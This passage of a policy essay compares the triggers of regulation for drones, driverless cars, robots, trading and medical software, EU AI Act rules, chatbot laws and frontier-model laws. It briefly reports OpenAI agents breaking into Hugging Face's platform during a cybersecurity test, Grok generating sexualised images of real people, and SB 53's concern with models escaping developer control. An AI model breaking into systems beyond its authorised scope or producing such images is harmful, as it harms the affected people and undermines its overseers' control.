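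The loosening also weakens the salience explanation for federal law. Most Americans were uneasy about riding in driverless cars in 2026, and several faults were widely publicized, including robotaxis driving around stopped school buses and into construction zones. NHTSA responded with warnings and investigations but went ahead with approvals. Publicity may explain some of the new driving standards, but the government made deployment easier despite it.

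### Reporting crashes

One federal rule already depends on capability. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires dozens of companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. If two identical cars hit the same lamp post at the same speed and suffered the same damage, but a person was driving one and the other was driving itself, the order might require a report only for the self-driving car's crash.

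The Trump administration reduced the reporting burden in 2025, according to Covington, but the reports still have consequences. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the driving system of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas. Investigators are examining how well the system changes lanes and responds to other vehicles and to objects blocking part of a lane. NHTSA can therefore step in after something goes wrong and examine how the software drives, even though it has no test for the software to pass beforehand.

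### Driving without supervision in California, Britain and Germany

Even with a federal exemption, Zoox would need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers in the state, InsideEVs reports. California's vehicle code defines autonomous technology by its ability to drive without the active physical control or monitoring of a human operator. A car with a steering wheel can meet that definition, and a car gets no special treatment for lacking one. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the vehicles for public use.

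California has also used weight as a trigger. For years its regulations kept autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more off public roads, including lorries whose software might have driven as well as a driverless taxi's. The limit fits the bodily-harm explanation, since the same driving mistake does more damage in a heavier vehicle. Lorry drivers' unions also opposed driverless lorries, so organised interests may have helped keep the limit in place.

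Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making capability the legal test. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel that way safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

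Perlo and colleagues describe how the Act assigns the driver's legal role to others. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys without a user in charge. They think these roles were easier to create because Britain already had extensive law on cars, and that robots in homes or schools would have no similar foundation. This supports the inherited-law explanation even though the Act's test is driving ability.

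German law assigns responsibility according to how much the vehicle can do. Perlo and colleagues explain that a person still counts as the driver at Level 3, where the car drives itself but can ask the person to take over. At Level 4, where the vehicle needs little human input, its "keeper", a role similar to an owner, is strictly liable for injuries. Who is liable therefore depends on how independently the software drives, even if the car would injure a pedestrian in the same way.

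International rules are also moving towards driving performance. In June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK. It has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA completes its own rulemaking, which Covington calls lengthy and uncertain.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable statute. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. The 2026 bill of the same name would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

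The bill would require each manufacturer to keep a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that its vehicles are safe. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026) explains that the case would have to address abilities such as responding to emergency vehicles and school buses and obeying local traffic laws. The bill would also permit vehicles without manual controls and require crash reports. Like NHTSA's current programme, it would replace rules about a vehicle's parts with rules about how it drives.

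A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that version, although she expected both parties to agree in the end. The bill would limit what states and cities can require, and critics also objected to its data provisions. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, lists a much wider margin, 48 to 1, for the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which would change NHTSA's exemption process, among other things.

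Lorries fall under a different agency and a different House committee. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, would create federal safety requirements for autonomous commercial vehicles, including incident reporting. It would also require a human operator aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, even if the software could drive without one. That requirement depends on who could be hurt and how badly. Covington reports that the industry has largely supported the bill. One reason may be that it would override some state regulations.

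The House transport bill was still contested in November, when campaigners petitioned Democrats to abandon it, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Federal agencies can still make exceptions for lorries without a new statute. The developer Aurora sought relief from rules requiring drivers to put warning devices around a stopped lorry, since a driverless lorry has nobody to do this. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused under President Biden, then granted a temporary waiver in January 2026. As with Zoox's brake pedal, an old rule that assumed a human driver became an unintended barrier to AI.

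### Robots in factories and homes

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which passed in 2023 and applies from January 2027, defines machinery by its physical features. Broadly, a machine has linked parts, at least one of which moves, and a source of power other than human or animal effort. That covers robot arms and domestic humanoids, though cars and aircraft have their own laws. It doesn't cover chatbots, but software can come under the regulation if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function, such as stopping a machine when somebody comes too close.

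Most of the requirements concern physical danger, such as those on emergency stops and the risk of trapping a person inside a machine. Manufacturers can assess most types of machine themselves, although Perlo and colleagues say that third-party bodies test machines for compliance. Certain listed types do require an outside body, including systems that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform safety functions. Two equally strong robot arms could therefore need different checks if only one has a safety system that learns.

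The regulation also prohibits an autonomous machine from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule suits a welding robot better than a general-purpose humanoid, whose selling point is that the owner can give it new tasks. Perlo and colleagues also see a contradiction between the regulation, which requires certain safety records to be available for a year, and the AI Act, which sets a minimum of six months for logs. A company could satisfy both by keeping the records for a year, so the larger problem is probably duplicate paperwork.

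Technical standards give manufacturers more detail. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots, including personal care robots. Guidance for robots that share a workspace with people limits how hard they may press on each part of the body, such as 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest. The limits are the same for a simple arm and one controlled by an advanced AI model.

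These standards can have good reason to depend on a robot's form, because the form itself can create the hazard. Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard for industrial robots that need to balance.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, although following one can help a company show that it complies with EU law. The United States has no workplace standard specific to robots, so employers must follow general rules on guarding machines and protecting workers from recognised dangers. A robot sold for medical treatment may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, depending on its intended use.

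A strong humanoid sold for housework in the United States generally needs no federal safety approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the robot proves dangerous, and injured owners can sue. By contrast, a paid pilot needs a certificate to fly a 249-gram drone. If the risk of bodily harm triggered the rules, the humanoid would face stricter rules than the drone, so this comparison supports the inherited-law explanation. The EU is a weaker test because its machinery rules already cover household machines.

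### Delivery robots on pavements

Rules for small delivery robots vary from place to place. Virginia passed the first American state law in 2017, allowing robots weighing up to 50 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 10 miles per hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed robots of up to 550 pounds. San Francisco was much stricter. In 2017 it allowed only testing, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots could go no faster than three miles per hour and had to have a person within 30 feet. Toronto banned the robots from pavements in 2021.

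A robot's weight, speed and location usually trigger the rules, and all three relate to how badly it could hurt or obstruct a pedestrian. But the robots were broadly similar in all four places, so the hazard can't explain why the laws differ so much. Organised interests are a more plausible explanation. Starship, which makes delivery robots, worked with legislators on Virginia's law, whose original weight limit suited the company's small robots. In Toronto, the city's accessibility committee sought a ban to protect disabled pedestrians.

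Local rules can apply regardless of a robot's capability. San Francisco required a person nearby even when a robot could complete a delivery alone. Larger delivery vehicles can fall under federal regulation once they use the road. Robomart has asked NHTSA to exempt a low-speed vehicle that has nobody on board.

### Robots defined by their silhouette

Two bills in Congress would apply to robots based on their shape. Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced one of them, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, in November 2025 to reduce the security risks of humanoids from certain countries. Its definition, quoted in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (Alden and Michael, 2026), covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The sponsors wanted to exclude robot vacuums, self-driving cars and fixed factory arms.

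The GUARD Act of 2026 would have intelligence agencies assess whether certain robots belong on the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's list of equipment that poses a security risk. The act defines these robots by whether they move on two or four limbs.

Alden and Michael, of the technology policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, point to wheeled robots with two arms. These robots can have the same cameras, network connections and security flaws as humanoids with legs, yet the definitions treat them differently.

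| Robot | Human-silhouette definition | Two-or-four-limbs definition |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid on two legs | Covered | Covered |
| Two-armed robot on wheels | Unclear | Not covered |
| Robot dog | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Six-legged robot | Probably not covered | Not covered |

A manufacturer might avoid the limb-count definition by putting the same computer and arms on wheels. Alden and Michael summarise their alternative as "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy", and the foundation has published definitions that legislators could copy. They also criticise ISO 8373, an international vocabulary standard for robots, because it gives little guidance on how to measure autonomy. Without a usable measure, legislators rely on visible features.

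Their criticism of silhouettes is convincing, but autonomy would be a poor trigger for these two bills. A humanoid that a foreign company controls remotely may have very little autonomy and still send video from inside a military base. A trigger based on access to the robot's data and controls would fit the danger better. The United States already has a similar rule for cars, which restricts connectivity and automated-driving technology linked to China or Russia. The SELF DRIVE bill would order a review of that rule.

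Autonomy would make more sense as a trigger for safety rules, because nobody is there to stop an unsupervised robot. But regulators would also need to consider the hazard. A robot vacuum works alone for hours and can do little harm, while a heavy machine under remote control can crush someone. Autonomy is also harder to check than shape. A customs officer can count a robot's legs but may need hours of testing to find out what it does alone.

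These bills are the best evidence in robot law for the salience explanation, since a human shape makes a machine more striking without making its data less secure. The organised-interest explanation also fits, because security officials and American robot makers could both gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Neither bill shows that human likeness alone leads to legislation, since the Humanoid ROBOT Act targets certain countries and the GUARD Act includes robot dogs.

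### The complaint that robots have too few rules

While Alden and Michael worry about laws that apply to the wrong robots, Perlo and colleagues worry that the newest robots have too few rules of any kind. They argue that drone law largely concerns machines that can't truly navigate on their own, and that laboratories used to testing locks and materials aren't equipped to judge a robot that makes its own decisions. A car mostly stays on roads, but a general-purpose robot could enter homes, schools and shops, each with different dangers and possibly a different regulator.

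Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before such robots go into public use, along with better benchmarks and clearer rules for monitoring robots after sale. EU law, for example, says that people must be able to correct a machine at all times, but they ask whether this means intervening in real time, which could protect someone standing next to the robot, or sending a software update later.

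A review of American, British and EU policy rates how well it covers 12 kinds of risk for traditional robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents. The review finds a significant lack of policy for all three technologies on five of those risks: lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, emotional attachment and transformative effects on society. Whether a technology has a body can't explain those gaps, since they appear for all three. Policy at least partly covers physical injury for all three, and the review found the most robust frameworks for physical and informational risks.

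The complaint of under-regulation is therefore strongest for capable robots in places without an established regulator, such as private homes. A strong union can also limit machines where statutes do little about lost jobs. Perlo and colleagues note that the International Longshoremen's Association, an American dockworkers' union, successfully challenged port automation.

### The triggers compared

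| Rule | Trigger | Strictness | Does capability enter? | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recreational drone registration and Remote ID | Weight over 250 grams | Registration and a broadcast signal | No | Hazard |
| Part 107 | Non-recreational flight | Pilot's certificate | A little, since a pilot must keep the drone in sight | Use, following older aviation law |
| Proposed Part 108 | Flight beyond the operator's sight | Approval before use | Yes | Capability and hazard |
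| EU drone categories | Weight, nearness to people, type of operation | From registration to approval | Yes, for autonomous drones | Mostly hazard |
| US vehicle standards | Being a motor vehicle; missing controls lead to an exemption process | Self-certification, or approval for an exemption | Only through the conditions of an exemption | Body parts, because of inherited law |
| NHTSA crash reporting | Automated driving or certain driver assistance | Incident reporting | Yes | Capability |
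| California permits | Ability to drive without human control or monitoring | Approval before use | Yes | Capability |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Driving without monitoring, safely and legally | Approval before use | Yes, including a driving standard | Capability |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Powered moving parts; certain learning safety systems | Self-certification or outside assessment | Partly | Hazard |
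| Pavement robot laws | Weight, speed and place | From simple limits to bans | Seldom | Hazard |
| US humanoid bills | Silhouette or number of limbs, for security purposes | Not yet law | No | Body |

Only the humanoid bills, which Congress has not passed, apply based on a body's shape when the danger lies elsewhere. The federal vehicle standards also depend on physical parts, but the drafters required pedals because they expected a human driver. Weight and speed limits are common, and most are plausibly connected to injury. Judging by these texts, hazard and inherited law explain more of the existing rules than salience does.

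Capability matters most where a machine replaces a pilot or driver whom the law already required. Its two parts, independence and skill, then tend to have opposite effects. In California and Britain, a vehicle that works without human supervision comes under stricter rules, but showing that it can drive safely helps the company get permission. Rules for driverless cars therefore don't simply tighten as the cars do harder tasks.

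## What triggers the rules for software without a body

Rules for software can't depend on physical features such as weight or shape, so legislators have based them on the field a program is used in, the decision it makes, the number of people who use it and, most recently, the amount of computing used to train it. Some of these rules are older than the personal computer, which makes it harder to claim that governments regulated machines first and software later.

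### Programs that trade shares

In the United States, brokers must automatically check every order before it reaches a stock exchange. The market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires controls that block orders above a customer's credit limit and orders that look like mistakes. Access to the exchange triggers the rule, regardless of how capable the software is. An order that a clerk types in gets the same checks as one from a sophisticated program.

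The rule looks like a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program's sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes.

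But the SEC had proposed the rule that January, mainly because some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges without any checks. The crash may have hastened the final vote, but it can't have caused the proposal. It much more clearly led to another rule. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. The crash was sudden and frightening, and it produced this rule quickly even though most people saw it only as a line on a screen.

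In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes and later paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market-access rule.

Some rules for trading software are as strict as those for machines. Since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at American brokers have had to register and pass an exam, much as a paid drone pilot does. Germany has required high-frequency traders to hold a licence since 2013. Trading programs don't put anyone's body at risk, so the bodily-harm explanation can't account for either rule. But governments had licensed brokers for decades and could easily extend the requirement to people who wrote programs for them.

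### Medical software and credit scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that runs on a server, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Although the program has no physical contact with patients, it needed approval before use, and the company first had to test it on 900 patients. It correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

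How independently a program works affects whether the FDA's rules apply to it. A 2016 statute exempts some programs that advise health professionals, provided that the professional can review the reasons for the advice and doesn't have to rely on it. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images. A program's capability matters mainly once the rules apply, when the company has to show how well the program works.

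A general-purpose chatbot may be able to discuss far more illnesses than IDx-DR can detect, but it usually falls outside these rules if the company doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. Its bad advice about a dose could still kill someone, so both products would need approval if bodily harm were the trigger. Whether device law applies depends instead on the maker's intended use, as it did long before chatbots.

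Lenders began using statistical scorecards in the late 1950s. Two American statutes from the 1970s, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, still govern much of how lenders use them. Applicants can dispute errors in their credit files, and a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons if asked. The same duties apply whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network made the decision, and no agency has to approve a model before a lender uses it.

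| Software | Trigger | Strictness | Does capability enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trading programs | Access to an exchange | Compulsory controls, and registration of the designers | No |
| US medical software | Intended medical use | Often approval before use | Yes, through independence and test results |
| US credit scoring | A decision about credit | Disclosure and liability | No |

These differences favour the inherited-law explanation. Each kind of software got roughly the rules its trade already had. Brokers were already supervised, medical devices were already tested, and lenders already had to give reasons for their decisions. Physical danger could also explain why medical software faces the strictest checks, but it doesn't explain why trading programs face stricter ones than credit scores, or why medical chatbots often escape those checks.

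Data protection law is a counterexample. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required organisations to get permission from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board, before keeping a computerised register of people. Sweden thus required prior approval for software without a body decades before it needed rules for delivery robots, and it had no older agency to give the task to. It later abandoned the permit system, but the case shows that people can be alarmed enough by invisible records to want strict rules.

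### Automated decisions and recommender systems in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can usually still ask a human to reconsider it.

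Whether the rules apply depends on how independently the software acts and how important the decision is. A crude formula that rejects loan applications on its own can come under Article 22, while a much more capable system that drafts advice for a loan officer may not. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a lender could have avoided the rule by having an employee approve every decision based on the score.

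The rules for recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, depend on the platform's size. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, every online platform that uses one, except those run by the smallest companies, must explain its main criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must also carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they pose to society, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

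A simple algorithm with 50 million users therefore faces stricter rules than a far more capable one with 50,000. This makes sense if the main danger is that software repeats the same harm across a population. It fits the inherited-law explanation less well, because the EU's older law on internet services mostly protected platforms from liability for what users posted. The 2022 act kept that protection and added a new system of supervision.

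### Four groups of rules in the AI Act

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing from October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The law has four main groups of rules:

- **Bans**, for instance on scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and on most systems that infer emotions at work or school.
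- **High-risk systems**, which need risk management, good data, logs and human oversight. An AI system enters this tier through the product it belongs to or because its use is on a list.
- **Transparency duties**, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **General-purpose models**, whose developers must document them and, for the most capable, assess and reduce large-scale risks.

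None of these groups requires a body. The bans, which are the strictest measures, apply almost entirely to things that software can do without a body, and none of them prohibits a kind of robot because of its form.

Osborne Clarke's *Beyond Software* (2026), a law firm's guide to robots under EU law, notes that the AI Act doesn't distinguish between software and physical AI. In practice, though, physical AI is more likely to be high-risk. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

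1. It is a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of one.
2. Those laws already require an outside body to assess the product.

EU law sorts medical devices into classes and requires an outside body to assess those in class IIa and above. If a device in these classes contains AI whose failure could endanger a patient, the AI Act classes the AI as high-risk and adds its own requirements. A similar system in a class I device, which the manufacturer can usually assess alone, wouldn't become high-risk by this route.

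The product route takes its decisions about what is dangerous directly from older law. It can also apply to software without a body, since EU medical device law covers many diagnostic programs.

The list of uses includes software for hiring, exams, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, as well as some uses in biometrics and critical infrastructure. No entry depends on how advanced the system is, although a provider can claim an exemption if its system performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers that claim this exemption to register their systems, but legislators kept the requirement in a simpler form.

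The AI Act's list of high-risk uses shows that legislators can define harm without physical injury. A hiring program is high-risk because it could unfairly deny someone a job. But the checks are lighter than those for many products. Providers of listed systems assess their own systems, apart from some biometric ones, while the product route applies only where an outside assessor is already involved. The AI Act may therefore subject embodied systems to stricter checks even if its wording is neutral about bodies.

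### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One of its largest changes concerns machinery, including most industrial robots.

The AI Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, officials write equivalent requirements into the product's own law. Cars and aircraft, including drones, were in Section B from the start. The 2026 amendments moved machinery there too, mainly so that manufacturers wouldn't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

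The high-risk rules will therefore apply directly to a program that sorts job applications but not to a factory robot. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, however, that the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace-safety policy, points out that the protection will depend on what those additions contain. The European Parliament or the member states could block them.

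The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only helps users, saves energy or speeds up a machine doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people or property. The European Union states in the preamble that being part of a regulated product does not by itself give an AI system a safety function. The trigger is therefore the hazard, and two programs in the same body can be treated differently. For example, software that plans a robot arm's movements to save electricity could stay outside the high-risk tier, while software that stops the same arm when someone reaches into its path would be inside it.

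### Later deadlines and a new ban

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
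| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay was 16 months for the listed uses, nearly all of which are software, and 12 months for products. Many systems will also be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules won't apply to a hiring program that a company sells before December 2027 unless the company later changes the program's design significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

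The official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the AI standards in October 2026. Machine makers could rely on existing safety standards, but there was no comparable set for software that screens job applicants. Part of the delay therefore came from having little older law to build on.

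Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. She is objecting to over-regulation by a law that mostly affects software, so many European companies would find it odd to hear that regulators ignore disembodied systems.

By contrast, legislators added the new ban to a Commission proposal of November 2025 that Cooley describes as originally a set of simplification measures. They added it after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children that winter. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, and also systems that can foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards.

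The salience explanation predicts this sequence, except that the images were vivid enough without a physical machine. About a year passed between the scandal and enforcement of the ban, while the less dramatic rules on hiring and credit were postponed to a date more than six years after the Commission first proposed them.

### Chatbots that act like friends

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots.

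Operators have several duties under the law:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled.
- They need a published procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide.
- If they know that a user is a child, they must give a reminder at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.
- From July 2027, they must report to the state each year on how often they referred users to crisis services.

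Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has disclosure, reporting and liability rules, but doesn't require approval before release.

The trigger is partly a capability, the ability to sustain a relationship with the user. The law may therefore cover a weak system that remembers a user's birthday but not a much stronger one that only proves theorems. It exempts simple smart speakers only if they don't sustain such a relationship. A companion chatbot can meet the definition whether it runs in an app, a plush toy or a humanoid.

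Calo's idea of social valence, that people respond to robots as if the robots were alive, therefore has more influence on chatbot law than on robot law. Balkin had argued that speech makes a machine seem human more than movement does, and chatbot laws are consistent with his view.

Other states followed quickly. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with such laws by June 2026, including California, and reports that the laws share basic protections for everyone and additional ones for children. They differ mainly in scope. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. In all 11 states, the duties fall on the organisation that offers the chatbot, whichever company's model it uses.

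*Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a review by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, finds that most of these laws exempt tools for customer service, office work and software development. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for children, while several other states require one every three hours. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

Definitions based on relationships are hard to apply. Washington's law, which Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares with California's, also refers to adaptive responses in natural language. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that the law could cover a company that uses an ordinary chatbot to build brand loyalty.

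Tennessee chose a narrower trigger. Since July 2026 it has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rule resembles long-standing state laws against people pretending to have a professional licence.

### Parents and technology companies

Organised interests are easy to find in the history of these laws. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) reports that legislators heard from parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after using companion chatbots. Those accounts also made the danger vivid, so they support the salience explanation too, though not the version that requires a body.

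Technology companies have tried to limit the laws. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that the industry opposed. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. California may have a chatbot law because of parents, but industry pressure may help explain why the law isn't stricter.

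The Federal Trade Commission, an older agency that enforces consumer protection law, played only a small part in regulating companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by the chatbots. States wrote most of the new duties from scratch. Because no agency had previously licensed conversation, the inherited-law explanation would have predicted a longer wait for these rules.

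Members of Congress have proposed federal rules too. Two bills are called the GUARD Act and have almost nothing else in common:

| | GUARD Act on chatbots | GUARD Act on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2025 | 2026 |
| Trigger | Conversation with users, and a user's age | Moving on two or four limbs |
| Main concern | Harm to children | Security risks from certain robots |
| Main measure | Age checks, and no AI companions for children | A review that could lead to restrictions |

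The chatbot bill would be the stricter of the two because it would ban a product for a large group of people. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it.

Congress has been slow to regulate AI. In *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, Constantin (July 2026) described a group of new AI bills, some with safeguards for children who use chatbots, and judged that almost none were likely to pass. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate AI by September but did not expect them to act quickly.

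Child safety has unusually broad support. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed officials to propose a federal law overriding many state rules, but not those on child safety. So a rule about chatbots and children had better political prospects than one about, say, biased hiring software, although neither system has a body.

### Frontier models

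Laws on frontier models come closest to regulating capability alone. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later training such as fine-tuning. The law applies whether the model ends up in an app, a toy or a robot, as the capability explanation predicts.

SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

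All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

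The EU sets a lower computing threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

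Publicity probably influenced the EU's rules for general-purpose models but did not prompt them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but member states were already discussing how to include them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, the European Parliament pushed for stronger duties.

The American laws are harder to reconcile with the salience explanation. When California passed SB 53, no AI model had caused a disaster of the size the law describes, so there was no crash to show on the news. There was also no machine to picture and no established regulator. Legislators were responding to researchers' forecasts and to what models could already do in tests.

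However, neither state requires approval before a company releases a model. A company needs federal permission to put a vehicle without a brake pedal on the road, but once it has published the required documents, it can release a model that might help someone build a weapon. If capability alone determined how strict the rules are, the model would face the stricter rule.

Capability may bring a system under the law, but the history of SB 53 suggests that organised interests help determine how much the law demands. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors, hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut their models down. Many technology companies opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 dropped those requirements and won the support of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude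 models.

### Why computing is a weak measure of capability

The amount of computing used to train a model is a stand-in for what legislators care about. Developers can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

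A threshold of this kind, like the 250-gram limit for drones, is easy to check but only roughly matches the danger. A 250-gram drone will hit the ground about as hard in 2030 as it did in 2015, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they need a third as much each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in the first year could be matched in the fourth by one that took about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold.

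This problem has already affected California's law. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes a large share of recent capability gains to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also says that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have usually been too high.

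SB 53 may still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure. One reply in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. A company with one such model is still a frontier developer. But duties specific to frontier models wouldn't apply to its smaller models, even if those were more capable than anything that existed when California wrote the law.

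According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models during a cybersecurity test. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. An AI company's advice on its own regulation deserves some suspicion, but this proposal would bring more of Anthropic's products under the law.

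### What each threshold would catch

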